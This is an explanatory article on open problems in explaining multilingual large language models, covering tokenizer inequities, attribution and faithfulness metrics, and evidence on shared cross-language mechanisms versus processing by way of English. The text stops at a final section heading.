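# Open problems in explaining multilingual large language models: scale, generated text and consistency across languages

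## Multilingual models and what counts as explaining them

A multilingual language model is a single neural network trained on text in many languages and used in all of them. Earlier systems that handled several languages were mostly built for translation and typically needed separate training for each pair of languages (Zhu, Supryadi and colleagues, *Multilingual Large Language Models*, 2024). From 2019 on, BERT and its successors learned from large collections of text in many languages at once, and much of what they learned in one language carried over to others. Today's chat assistants likewise use one network to answer questions in many languages, such as English, Thai and Finnish.

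Explaining a multilingual language model means giving a person an account of why it produced a particular output, or of how it works inside, that matches what the network computed. Researchers have many methods for this, but they developed most of them on English text, on small models, or on models that classify text rather than generate it. They don't yet know how well these methods work on very large models that write freely in dozens of languages.

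### Tokens, and why some languages need more of them

Before a language model processes text, a separate program called the tokenizer splits the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. A token can be a whole word, a fragment of a word, a single character or a single byte. Most tokenizers use byte pair encoding, which starts from the smallest units and repeatedly merges the adjacent pair that occurs most often in a sample of text, until the vocabulary reaches a set size. Strings that are common in the sample therefore end up as single tokens, and rare ones stay split into several.

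The effect on different languages can be large. OpenAI's *Hello GPT‑4o* (2024) lists token counts for the same short greeting in 20 languages under the company's older tokenizer and a new one. The English version took 27 tokens under the older tokenizer, the Hindi 90 and the Telugu 159. The new tokenizer reduced these to 24, 31 and 45, so the Telugu count fell from almost six times the English count to a little under twice.

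*Do All Languages Cost the Same?* (2023) attributes the gap between languages in ChatGPT to its tokenizer's training sample, which was mainly Latin-script text and mostly English. The sample is not the only cause, because a disparity remained when the same study trained tokenizers on parallel text, with equal content in every script. Part of the rest is probably due to how computers store characters. An English letter takes one byte and a Cyrillic or Devanagari character takes two or three, so merging starts from a longer sequence of bytes for the same number of characters. Many tokenizers also split text at spaces before merging, which can affect some languages more than others, according to *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities* (2025).

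BLOOM, an early open multilingual model, had a vocabulary of about 250,000 entries, while English-centred models of its time had around 32,000. But a bigger vocabulary helps less than one might expect, because how the entries are divided among languages matters more. In *The Tokenizer Tax Across 24 European Languages*, Ovcharov (2026) compared how six tokenizers split the Ukrainian word for "responsibility". Llama 3.3 splits it into four tokens and DeepSeek V3 into eight, although both have vocabularies of about 128,000. Qwen3, with 151,000, needs nine. In *Tokka-Bench*, Gubler (2026) compared seven tokenizers within each of 100 languages and likewise concluded that allocation matters more than size.

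On parallel text, Ovcharov found an average of 1.2 tokens per word for English, 2.7 for Ukrainian and 3.1 for Greek, with Qwen3 reaching 5.7 on Greek. Tokens per word overstates the gap for languages that build long words, such as Finnish, where one word often translates to several English words. Gubler advises against comparing such figures across languages at all. Counting tokens for a whole translated sentence, as in the greeting, avoids the problem of differing word lengths.

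An explanation method that scores each token gives one score to an English word and perhaps nine to its Ukrainian counterpart, so whoever uses the method has to decide how to combine the nine.

### Layers, the residual stream, and two kinds of model

The model turns each token into a vector, a list of some thousands of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe this in terms of the residual stream: the vector at each token position, which every layer reads from and adds to. A layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from other positions, and a feed-forward block then processes each position by itself. Both parts add their result to what is already there:

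new state = old state + attention output + feed-forward output

After the last layer, an output matrix converts the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a further step turns these scores into probabilities. Because each layer adds its output to the vector, researchers can estimate how much each component contributed to the chosen token's score. They can also apply the output matrix to an intermediate state to see which tokens score highest there, a method called the "logit lens".

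Encoders and decoders differ in which positions attention can draw on. In an encoder, every position can draw on the whole text. The encoder produces vectors that represent the text, and usually a small classifier on top uses them to make one decision, such as whether a message is spam. mBERT and XLM-R, the standard multilingual models of several years ago, are encoders. In a decoder, such as Llama, Qwen or Gemma, each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. The model predicts the next token, appends it to the text, and runs again. Zhu and colleagues describe how developers at first preferred encoders or encoder-decoder hybrids, then moved to pure decoders after the success of the GPT models.

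This changes what there is to explain. An encoder that classifies a review has produced one probability. A decoder that writes a 200-token answer has made 200 predictions, and each depends on the tokens before it:

P(t₁, …, tₙ) = P(t₁) × P(t₂ | t₁) × … × P(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

Asking which words in the prompt led to an answer still makes sense, but no single number in the model corresponds to that answer the way the classifier's probability corresponds to its prediction.

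### The main methods

Input attribution, the type of explanation closest to the text, gives each input token a score for how much it contributed to an output. The simplest version deletes a token and measures the change in the predicted word's probability. If f(x) is that probability given the whole input, token i gets the score f(x) − f(x without i). Gradient methods instead measure how steeply the output changes when the vector of token i changes slightly. Two popular tools, LIME and SHAP, run the model on many altered copies of the input. LIME fits a simple model to the results, while SHAP averages a token's contribution over different combinations of the other tokens.

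A probe tests whether a network's internal activations contain a particular piece of information. For example, to find out whether a certain layer registers that a text is in Spanish, a researcher collects residual-stream vectors from Spanish and non-Spanish texts and trains a small classifier to tell them apart. The classifier is commonly a logistic regression, given in *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts* (2024) as P(y = 1 | x) = σ(xW), where x is the vector, W is a learned set of weights, and σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. If the probe does well on new texts, the layer contains the information, but the model may not use it. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, stress that probes find correlations, not causes.

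Activation patching tests whether a model's internal state at a given point causes its output. A researcher runs the model on "The capital of France is" and then on "The capital of Japan is", replacing the state at one layer and position in the second run with the corresponding state from the first. If the model now answers "Paris", the copied state carried the information that determined the answer. If it still answers "Tokyo", that state was not enough to change the answer, though it may contribute alongside others. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that such a test holds only for the distribution of inputs used in it, so a result from English prompts about capitals does not establish the same result for other languages or subjects.

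Patching works best when one knows which piece of the state to move, and single neurons turn out to be poor pieces, since one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is that a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so they have to overlap. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate them. It is a second, simpler network that learns to rewrite each activation vector x as a sum of a few directions from a very large set:

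x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here b is a constant, the d's are the learned directions, and nearly all of the f's are zero for any given input. Each direction is a dictionary feature and ideally stands for one concept. (Cross-layer transcoders, a newer method, apply a similar idea to the computation between layers.) The autoencoder only produces candidate features. Researchers still have to check what each one responds to, and then intervene on it to see whether it has any effect.

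Finally, the model can write its own explanation, either after the answer or before it, in which case the text is called a reasoning trace or chain of thought. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, notes that researchers introduced reasoning traces mainly to get better answers, and that explanation was a secondary use. Written explanations need no access to the model's internals, and anyone who knows the language can read them. However, they are also model output, and a trace can be coherent and still justify an answer that the model would have given anyway.

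### Internals and decisions

Sharkey and colleagues separate research into why a model made one decision from research into how it solves a whole class of problems. Input attribution and written explanations mostly belong to the first kind, and probes and dictionary features to the second. Patching can serve either, depending on whether researchers patch one prompt or hundreds.

In multilingual work, it is easy to confuse explaining a model with explaining one of its outputs. Suppose a study finds that a model's middle layers have nearly the same internal states for a Tamil sentence and its English translation. This would be a discovery about how the model handles languages, but a Tamil speaker could not learn from it which part of her complaint made the model classify it as spam. A correct list of the words that mattered in her complaint would also reveal little about how the model processes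 Tamil in general.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, gave the definitions that most later work uses. An explanation is faithful to the extent that it accurately reflects the process behind the model's prediction, and plausible to the extent that people find it convincing. To show why the difference matters, they describe a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation that the judge takes for the model's real reasoning. An explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst case.

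Jacovi and Goldberg therefore argue that faithfulness cannot be measured by asking people to rate explanations or by checking whether users do better with the explanations than without. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though every highlight was false. Jacovi and Goldberg also think that perfect faithfulness is impossible, because an explanation simplifies and so loses something, and that researchers should instead measure how faithful an explanation is.

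But measure it how, if nobody can observe the true reasons directly? For highlighted words the usual answer is to erase text and see what the model does. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven English datasets with evidence marked by people, set out two such tests. Let x be the input, r the words that the explanation cites, and p the probability that the model gives to the class it originally predicted. Then

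comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without r)

sufficiency = p(x) − p(r alone)

Comprehensiveness measures how much the prediction weakens when the cited words are removed, so a high value is good. Sufficiency has a confusing name, because a value near zero is good: it measures how much the prediction weakens when only the cited words are kept.

In an invented example, a classifier assigns a probability of 0.95 to the class "negative" for the text "The battery was dead after two days and the shop refused a refund". Three explanations of that decision might score as follows.

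| Cited words | p without them | Comprehensiveness | p from them alone | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dead, refused | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.91 | 0.04 |
| dead | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.88 | 0.07 |
| battery, shop | 0.94 | 0.01 | 0.52 | 0.43 |

Citing "dead" and "refused" does well on both tests, and citing "battery" and "shop" fails both. The explanation in the middle row cites only "dead", which is nearly enough by itself to produce the verdict. Yet removing "dead" changes little, because "refused" still supports the same verdict, so the explanation includes one real reason but omits another. Comprehensiveness can even be negative, when the model grows more confident after the cited words are deleted.

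Attribution methods give each token a score, so selecting the important tokens requires a cut-off. DeYoung and colleagues either take as many top-scoring tokens as people marked on average in that dataset, or average the result over the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of tokens. Their figures for film reviews, which use the averaged version, show that methods can rank differently on plausibility and faithfulness. Attention weights matched the human-marked evidence better than LIME did (0.417 against 0.280, on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking). LIME did better on comprehensiveness, scoring 0.187 against 0.129 for attention and 0.058 for random scores. The two methods were about level on sufficiency.

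Scores from different papers may not be directly comparable, because some papers reverse the sign. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020), for example, defines sufficiency so that higher is better. It also points out that evidence marked by people does not necessarily score well on either test, which is a problem for work that treats such evidence as the gold standard. Both tests also give the model text with parts removed, which may be unlike anything in its training data.

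Written explanations need a different approach because there is nothing in the input to delete. One widely used test, which Sun describes, inserts a word that changes the model's answer and checks whether the explanation mentions that word. Some researchers object that this measures only whether the model's outputs are consistent with each other, and Sun regards the question as open.

### What it means for languages to agree

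The same classifier could also receive the review in German: "Der Akku war nach zwei Tagen tot, und der Laden verweigerte die Erstattung." At least three things could match or differ between the two versions.

The answer could be the same in both languages, such as "negative". This is the easiest kind of agreement to check, and many benchmarks check it. The explanation could also be the same. For example, "dead" could have the top score in English and "tot" in German, or the written reasons could make the same point. Below, explanation consistency means this second kind of agreement, between the explanations of the same decision on the same content in two languages. Finally, the internal mechanism could be the same, so that the same features and layers produce the answer, and patching a state from the German run into the English one doesn't change the outcome.

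None of these guarantees the others. The model could call both reviews negative, but because of "dead" in English and "verweigerte" (refused) in German. Two explanations could coincide only because the attribution method favours, say, rare words in both languages. A model could also use a shared mechanism to arrive at the right concept, yet give different answers because it fails to produce the word for that concept in a language it handles poorly.

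When two explanations differ, either the model relied on different evidence in each language, or it relied on the same evidence and the explanation method got one of the languages wrong. Explanation consistency alone cannot distinguish these cases. Doing so also requires a faithfulness test that works equally well in both languages.

### What the field had done by 2025

Resck, Augenstein and Korhonen (2025) believe their survey, *Explainability and Interpretability of Multilingual Large Language Models*, is the first comprehensive one in this area. They searched three large archives with keywords that included every language with more than a million speakers, found 721 candidate papers, and kept 226 after two rounds of screening.

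Their main finding is that researchers mostly apply existing methods, built for English or a handful of well-resourced languages, to multilingual models with little or no change. Some work on probes, neurons and the geometry of internal states was an exception. They found hardly any metrics designed for multilingual models.

Low-resource languages, those with little text available for training, appear in only 8 per cent of the papers. The survey counts a language as low-resource if it makes up less than 0.1 per cent of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Much of the work on these languages applies LIME or SHAP to a task such as hate speech detection. Among papers on better-resourced languages, 30 per cent deal with Chinese, often as a generic "non-English" test case. Resck and colleagues say that written explanations need to be more faithful and that their consistency across languages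 needs better evaluation.

The survey aims to be representative rather than complete, and it notes that sorting papers into categories took some judgement. The search ended in February 2025, so the counts describe the field at that time. Even so, 8 per cent is low enough that a somewhat different selection of papers would hardly change the conclusion.

Three problems remain open: generated text, scale and consistency across languages. Many explanation methods assume one input and one label, and it is unclear how they apply when the output is a paragraph. Tracing a mechanism takes a great deal of computation and labour, and a result from a small model may not hold for a very large one. It is also unclear how to tell whether explanations of the same decision agree across languages, and what to conclude when they do not.

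The difficulty of these problems depends partly on how the models work internally, and there are three views on this. The first is that the languages share a single internal mechanism. The second is that a model generates text in other languages by way of English. The third is that current measurements are not enough to determine which of the first two is right.

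## The view that languages share one internal mechanism

On this view, a multilingual model converts text in any language into the same internal concepts, uses those concepts to work out its answer, and then puts the answer into words in the output language. Only the first and last steps would differ between languages, so an explanation of the middle step for English would also apply to Tamil and Finnish.

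Similar internal states in two languages are only weak evidence that the languages share one mechanism, and so is a successful probe. The best evidence comes from a newer method that traces which features lead to which others as the model produces an output.

### From transcoder to attribution graph

A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts a feed-forward block's output vector from its input vector, using only a few dictionary features. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer's block and of every later block. A concept that matters in ten layers then needs one feature instead of the ten copies that a layer-by-layer method might need.

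Let xₖ be the residual-stream vector at layer k. The transcoder computes the feature activations aₖ from it, and then predicts the block's output ŷₖ from the features of this layer and all earlier ones:

aₖ = JumpReLU(Eₖxₖ)

ŷₖ = D₁ₖa₁ + D₂ₖa₂ + … + Dₖₖaₖ

The transcoder learns the matrices E and D, and JumpReLU sets every activation below a learned threshold to zero. Training reduces the squared difference between the predicted and real outputs and penalises active features. On the order of a hundred features remain active at each token position.

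Researchers can run a copy of the model with the transcoder in place of its feed-forward blocks. When Ameisen and colleagues did this for an 18-layer model with their largest transcoder, the copy's most likely next token matched the original's on only half of the test prompts. To study a single prompt, they therefore add back what the transcoder fails to reproduce at each layer and reuse the attention pattern from the original run. The copy's output then matches the original's exactly, although the copy could still produce it by a different mechanism.

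An attribution graph is a map of this corrected copy for one prompt. Its nodes are the active features, the input tokens, the error corrections and the candidate output tokens. The edge from feature s to feature t has the weight

A(s→t) = activation of s × w(s→t)

where w is the strength of the connection between them. If s has an activation of 4 and the connection has a strength of 0.5, then s adds 2 to the input of t. With attention held fixed, these contributions simply add up.

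Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues prune it. They keep the nodes that together account for about 80 per cent of the influence on the output, then the edges that account for about 98 per cent of the influence that remains. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one five-hundredth of the edges. They chose these thresholds by hand to make the graphs readable, and they call them arbitrary. A researcher then labels each remaining feature by looking at the texts that activate it, and groups features that seem to have the same function. The result is a hypothesis about the original model, which researchers test by strengthening or suppressing a group of features in that model and observing how the output changes.

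### One question in English, French and Chinese

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024. They asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. In all three graphs, features for smallness and for opposites led to features for largeness. Other features detected the language of the prompt, partly from the opening quotation mark, and steered the output to the word for "large" in that language.

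Of the 27 features in the groups they labelled multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 survived pruning in all three graphs. So most of the features were present in each language, but the ones with the most influence on the answer varied a good deal.

The interventions are stronger evidence. Lindsey and colleagues replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms taken from an English prompt, and the model then gave a synonym of "small" in whichever language the prompt used. When they replaced the features for smallness with English features for heat, it gave the opposite of "hot" in each language. Replacing the features that detected the prompt's language changed the language of the answer but not its meaning. The synonym features had to be raised to six times their normal activation, which is unnatural, but they began to take effect at about the same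 strength in all three languages, four times normal. It would be surprising for English features to work this well in Chinese if the languages had separate mechanisms for opposites.

This is one question, though, and the researchers chose it because the method worked on it. They report that attribution graphs give them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try. The graph also misses a step, because the features for opposites seem to act by changing the model's attention patterns, which the method takes as given.

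Lindsey and colleagues therefore ran a broader test using paragraphs on many topics, with French and Chinese translations written by Claude. For each pair of languages and each layer, they divided the number of features active in both versions by the number active in either, and compared the result with unrelated paragraphs. Overlap was low at the beginning and end of the model and higher in the middle. It also grew with model size. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku shares more than twice the proportion of its features between languages that a smaller model does. The increase was largest for English and Chinese and for French and Chinese, pairs that don't share an alphabet. This is encouraging for the shared-mechanism view, because the models people use are much larger than either of these. But with only two models compared,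 the increase could be due to some difference between them other than size.

Even here, the shared features for "large" had stronger direct connections to the English word than to its French or Chinese equivalents. Lindsey and colleagues describe English as the model's default output.

### Varying the share of English

Researchers outside Anthropic cannot retrain Claude with less English to test whether its languages would still share features. Several groups have since rebuilt the attribution-graph method for small open models, according to Neuronpedia, a platform for interpretability research. In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026) also trained their own models. They wanted to reconcile evidence of shared features with earlier findings by Wendler and colleagues that intermediate layers favoured English words.

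They trained models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. English made up 20, 50, 70 or 90 per cent of the training text, and the rest was split equally among the other four languages. For each mixture they trained a 12-layer model with about 178 million parameters on web text, and a 4-layer model with about 69 million parameters on simple stories. They also trained a 12-layer model on equal parts of the four languages other than English. They trained the tokenizer on equal amounts of all five languages so that it would not favour English.

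To measure how multilingual a feature is, Harrasse and colleagues count the text sequences in each language that activate it. If p₁ to p₅ are the five languages' shares of that count, the score is the entropy of the shares, scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + p₅ ln p₅) / ln 5

Two invented features, each active on 100 sequences, show how it behaves.

| Feature | English | German | French | Arabic | Chinese | Score |
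|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French-specific | 1 | 1 | 96 | 1 | 1 | 0.14 |
| Shared | 24 | 22 | 20 | 18 | 16 | 0.99 |

For the French-specific feature, the share of 0.96 contributes 0.04 to the sum, and the four shares of 0.01 together contribute 0.18. The total of 0.22, divided by ln 5 (about 1.61), gives 0.14. A feature that responds equally to English and German and to no other language would score 0.43.

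Harrasse and colleagues averaged this score over the features of each layer, weighting features by how often they are active. In the 12-layer models, the average starts low, rises steeply towards the middle and falls again near the output. The curve is an inverted U, as the survey *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes it, although Harrasse and colleagues call it U-shaped. The shape was the same for every share of English in the training data, and it also appeared in the model trained without English, with a peak in layers 5 and 6.

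This last result is probably the most important one in the paper. A model trained without English can't route everything through English, so multilingual middle layers don't depend on having English as a hub. A model trained mostly on English might still use its middle layers differently.

The pattern did not appear in the 4-layer model, whose layers all scored about the same. Llama-3.2-1B, an existing model that Harrasse and colleagues included for comparison, showed the rise and fall, but one version of its score jumped in the final layer, possibly because of how they trained its transcoder. Even the larger of their own models is hundreds of times smaller than the 70-billion-parameter models that have been in common use for years.

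The score also measures only where a feature is active, not what effect it has. A feature that responds to full stops would score close to 1, but this would not be evidence of shared concepts. *Recurrence Is Not Enough* (2026) addresses this gap in two generations of Google's Gemma models by testing whether a feature that triggers translation still does so when the languages of the instruction, source and target change.

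Harrasse and colleagues examine this view with attribution graphs, pruned to keep 80 per cent of node influence. For edges, their main text gives a threshold of 95 per cent and their appendix gives 85. When the model had to complete a list of seasons or find an opposite, the middle of the graph consisted of feature groups that were active in several languages. When it had to supply a preposition, as after the French for "I drank a cup", the groups were mostly specific to one language. The researchers grouped features by hand, based on similar descriptions and example texts, so someone else might well group them differently. They then checked the groups by intervention.

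### Grammar in 29 languages

The prepositions raise the question of whether models share grammar at all, or only meaning. Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, tested verb agreement, as in "I speak" and "she speaks", in 29 languages and five families of open models. They used activation patching on attention heads, the separate units that make up an attention layer. They patched one head's output from a prompt that called for one verb form into a prompt that called for another, and measured how far this restored the preference for the first form:

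recovery = (preference after patching − preference before) / (preference in the original run − preference before)

Doing this for every head gives a map of which heads matter in a given language, and Gidi and colleagues correlated these maps across languages. The maps were clearly similar among languages whose verbs change with the subject, even when the languages weren't closely related. They were much less similar to the maps for languages such as Chinese, whose verbs don't change. English falls in between because only its third person singular has a special ending, and its map moved closer to those of the conjugating languages only for third person singular verbs.

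The heads that mattered in two languages also attended to similar things, with an average similarity of 0.93. That figure is less impressive than it looks, because it was calculated from only three coarse categories (the pronoun, the verb's infinitive and everything else), and most of the attention went to "everything else". The prompts were also artificial, more like entries in a conjugation table than sentences, and the study kept only verbs that the model conjugated correctly.

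Even so, this is a useful correction to the simplest version of the view. Gidi and colleagues used a different method and many more languages, and they also found shared mechanisms, but the amount of sharing depended on whether two languages require the same operation. An account of agreement based on Spanish may well apply to Russian, but there is little reason to expect it to apply to Chinese.

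### The parts that belong to one language

Proponents of this view accept that some parts of a model are specific to particular languages. A model has to recognise Thai script and produce Thai words, for example, and researchers have looked for the parts that do this.

Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, computed for single neurons the same kind of entropy that Harrasse and colleagues later used, but looked for the lowest scores. They decided in advance to count the lowest-scoring 1 per cent as language-specific, so the total of about 23,000 out of 2.29 million neurons in the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 reflects that choice. The second layer had about 7,000 of these neurons, layers 5 to 47 only about 100 each, and the last four layers more than 1,000 each. This fits a model that is language-specific at both ends and shared in between.

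When Tang and colleagues switched off the model's Chinese neurons, its Chinese answers, scored by GPT-4 on a ten-point scale, fell from 4.30 to 2.46. Switching off random neurons lowered the score only to 4.18. Raising the activation of a language's neurons also made the model more likely to answer in that language, from 40 to 99 per cent of the time for Indonesian. But the neurons were not entirely specific to one language. Switching off the Spanish neurons lowered the score for French answers from 4.19 to 2.57, almost as far as switching off the French ones (2.50).

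*Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2025) points out that whether a neuron counts as language-specific also depends on which languages the study compares. A neuron that responds to both Ukrainian and Russian looks specific to Ukrainian if the study leaves out Russian.

Some of these neurons may respond to a writing system more than to a language. When Tang and colleagues switched off the neurons for Simplified Chinese, the model answered in a mix of Traditional Chinese characters and English. About a quarter of the Chinese and Japanese neurons were the same, probably because the two languages share characters. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) later applied the entropy method to both neurons and dictionary features, and reached the conclusion stated in its title.

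In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025) repeated the search with dictionary features instead of neurons, a method they called SAE-LAPE. They compared 15 languages in Llama 3.2 1B. They counted a feature as language-specific if it was active on more than 10 per cent of the tokens and in at least 98 per cent of the texts in one language, and if its activation rate in every other language was below half of its highest rate. Of about two million features, 540 met these conditions. A feature for a single Thai word could never meet them, so the 540 do not include everything in the model that is specific to a language.

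Most of the 540 language-specific features were in the middle to late layers, while features shared by nine or more languages were concentrated in the early to middle layers. Tang and colleagues, however, had also found many language-specific neurons near the input. The difference may come from the choice of model, since language-specific neurons in Llama 3.2 1B were distributed much like the features. Suppressing a language's features made the model worse at predicting text in that language and had relatively little effect on other languages.

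Harrasse and colleagues likewise traced the choice of output language to a small number of late features, some of them active on more than half of all tokens in their language. When they removed one language's features and added another's, the right word in the new language moved up the ranking, but getting it to the top usually took further adjustments. (They also report that the features specific to other languages overlap with the English ones by 77 to 84 per cent. It is hard to know what this means. By their definition at least half of the sequences that activate such a feature must come from its language, so almost no feature could qualify for two.)

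*Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) casts doubt on how compact this language switch is. It tested sets of up to 100 features from a small and a large dictionary, at two steering strengths, and found none that changed the output language. The studies used different models and different methods for choosing and steering features, and it is not clear which difference explains the disagreement. One cannot assume that every model has a handful of features that control which language it writes.

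### Why shared machinery still gives worse answers

If languages share one internal mechanism, we still need to explain why models perform better in English. Harrasse and colleagues investigated this by comparing successful and failed prompts.

Tokenization is part of their explanation. Their tokenizer was trained on equal amounts of all five languages but averaged 1.97 tokens per word in Arabic, against 1.53 in English. By their measure, 89 per cent of the Arabic fragments had no meaning of their own, compared with 58 per cent in English. The first few layers therefore have to reassemble words before doing anything else, and a weaker signal reaches the shared features. The more a language's words were split, the weaker the connections were from its tokens to the features needed for the answer (correlation −0.82).

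The shared features can also be missing. When asked for the opposite of "men" in English, the model trained on 90 per cent English activated a group of features for men and women. In Arabic, it did not activate that group and failed to answer correctly. When Harrasse and colleagues added the group to the Arabic run, the model gave the right answer. They tried a range of strengths, up to 30 times the basic level, and kept whichever worked best, so the result shows that these features can produce the answer if amplified enough, but it is weaker evidence that their absence caused the failure.

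Further training on Arabic, Chinese or German mainly changed the late layers, which contain the features for choosing words in each language. Harrasse and colleagues conclude that non-English failures come more from weak connections into and out of the shared space than from its absence. Their evidence for this comes largely from two kinds of question, opposites and categories, in five languages.

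In the 90 per cent model, Arabic made up 2.5 per cent of the training text, 25 times the cut-off below which Resck and colleagues count a language as low-resource. Even so, Arabic lacked a group of features that English used. The case for a shared mechanism is therefore good for languages with plenty of text, but almost untested for low-resource ones.

### What one account could cover

If the view is broadly right, explaining how a model handles a new language takes much less work. A researcher could label a middle-layer feature using English texts, then reuse the label when the feature is active on a Tamil complaint, after checking that changing the feature has the same effect there. The researcher might find that the model classified the complaint as spam because of a feature for unsolicited offers, and someone could explain this to the complaint's author in Tamil.

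They would still have to trace the early layers for Tamil, where the model joins word fragments, to find out which of her words activated that feature. They would also need a separate account of the late layers to explain why the model chose one Tamil word over another in a reply. Harrasse and colleagues locate most of the failures outside English in these early and late layers, so an account built on English would be least complete for the languages in which the model is most often wrong.

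## The view that models generate text by way of English

Some of the evidence for shared concepts also suggests that English has a special role. Lindsey and colleagues found that the shared features for "large" in Claude 3.5 Haiku connect more strongly to the English word than to the French or Chinese one. Other researchers think English matters much more, and that a model translating French into Chinese first arrives at an English word, or something close to one, and converts it into Chinese only at the end.

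Models could plausibly generate text by way of English. *Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) reports that English made up 89.7 per cent of Llama 2's training text, and Chinese only 0.13 per cent. A network trained on so little Chinese could do well by reusing what it learned from English. Users can already get better answers in other languages by having the question translated into English first. Wendler and colleagues investigated whether a model also works through English internally without being told to.

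### Reading intermediate states as words

Their main tool was the logit lens, which applies the model's output matrix to an intermediate state. If xₖ is the residual-stream vector at layer k, the lens computes

pₖ = softmax(W · norm(xₖ))

Here norm is the rescaling that the model applies after its last layer, and W is the output matrix. Softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum. The model does this calculation once, at the end, but a researcher using the lens does it at every layer, as if the model had stopped there.

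Suppose a vocabulary had only three words, and a middle-layer state gave a score of 6 to "flower", 4 to the Chinese 花 and 2 to the French "fleur". The probabilities would be about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. Because a modest lead in score gives a word most of the probability, a state that represents the concept of a flower and is only slightly closer to the English word than to the Chinese one looks almost purely English through the lens. The lens also does not show any information in the state that is irrelevant to the next token.

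### From French to Chinese

The lens reads one token at a time, so Wendler and colleagues looked for words that are a single token in both Chinese and English, and found 139. In one task, the prompt listed four French words with their Chinese translations, and then a fifth French word for the model to translate. These prompts contained no English. In two other tasks, the model had to repeat a Chinese word or fill in a blank in a Chinese sentence.

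The largest Llama 2 has 80 layers. In the first 40, neither the correct Chinese word nor its English translation had any noticeable probability. From layer 41 to layer 70, the English word was more probable, and the Chinese word overtook it only in the last ten layers. The two smaller Llama 2 models showed the same pattern, as did Mistral-7B, a model from a different company. Results for French, German and Russian were similar.

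The only exception was repeating Chinese words, where the probability of Chinese rose alongside that of English. In the other languages, English came first even when the model only had to copy a word. Wendler and colleagues suspect that tokenization is partly responsible, since every Chinese word they used had its own token but only 13 per cent of the Russian words did.

Wendler and colleagues conclude that Llama 2 works with concepts, and that these lie closer to English words than to words in other languages because of the model's training data. They stop short of claiming that it translates everything into English and back. They also measured how closely each state aligned with the vocabulary's output vectors in general. The alignment stayed at around 20 per cent until about layer 70, then rose to 30 per cent as Chinese replaced English. Most of a middle-layer state therefore points in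 directions that hardly affect the word scores, and could hold the context, the target language or other information that later layers use.

### Sentences with many possible endings

In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025), Schut, Gal and Farquhar studied open-ended writing rather than single words with one right answer. They had four models write 720 sentences each from short openings in French, German, Dutch and Mandarin. For each word a model wrote, GPT-4o looked for the closest match among the English words that the logit lens had produced. If it found an exact translation or a close synonym, they counted the word as chosen in English.

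The share was 70 per cent for Gemma 2 27B, 68 for Mixtral 8x22B, 55 for Llama 3.1 70B and 50 for Aya-23-35B, a model trained on 23 languages. It also depended on the type of word. Nouns and verbs often went through English, but in Llama and Aya, prepositions and articles rarely did. For example, when Llama continued a French sentence about a boat, the words for water, lake and sun appeared in English first, but "du" and "le" did not.

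A word counts if just one of the decoded tokens matches, and the test cannot distinguish the two languages when a word is spelled the same in both, such as the Dutch "water". These percentages therefore do not measure the share of words for which English was dominant.

Schut and colleagues then tested whether English states have more influence on what a model writes. They built steering vectors by taking the average state on sentences about a topic, such as animals, and subtracting the average state on other sentences. Adding a multiple of this vector v while the model writes should push it towards the topic:

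new state = old state + γv

Vectors built from English sentences worked better than vectors built from the language the model was writing in. For each topic, the vectors from different languages pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction). Schut and colleagues argue that if the model's concepts were neutral between languages, all these vectors should work equally well.

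Another possible explanation is that models represent English sentences more accurately because they were trained on far more English, so English examples give a less noisy estimate of a direction that all the languages share. The experiment doesn't distinguish this explanation from the view that models make their decisions in English.

In a third experiment, Schut and colleagues mixed the models' internal states for a question about a capital city asked in two languages. The models were about as accurate as before, which suggests that the languages share the fact, but they tended to answer in English. Schut and colleagues also cite a study in which models trained extensively on Japanese favoured Japanese internally. The special role probably belongs to whichever language dominates the training text.

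### Moving a state from a good translation into a bad one

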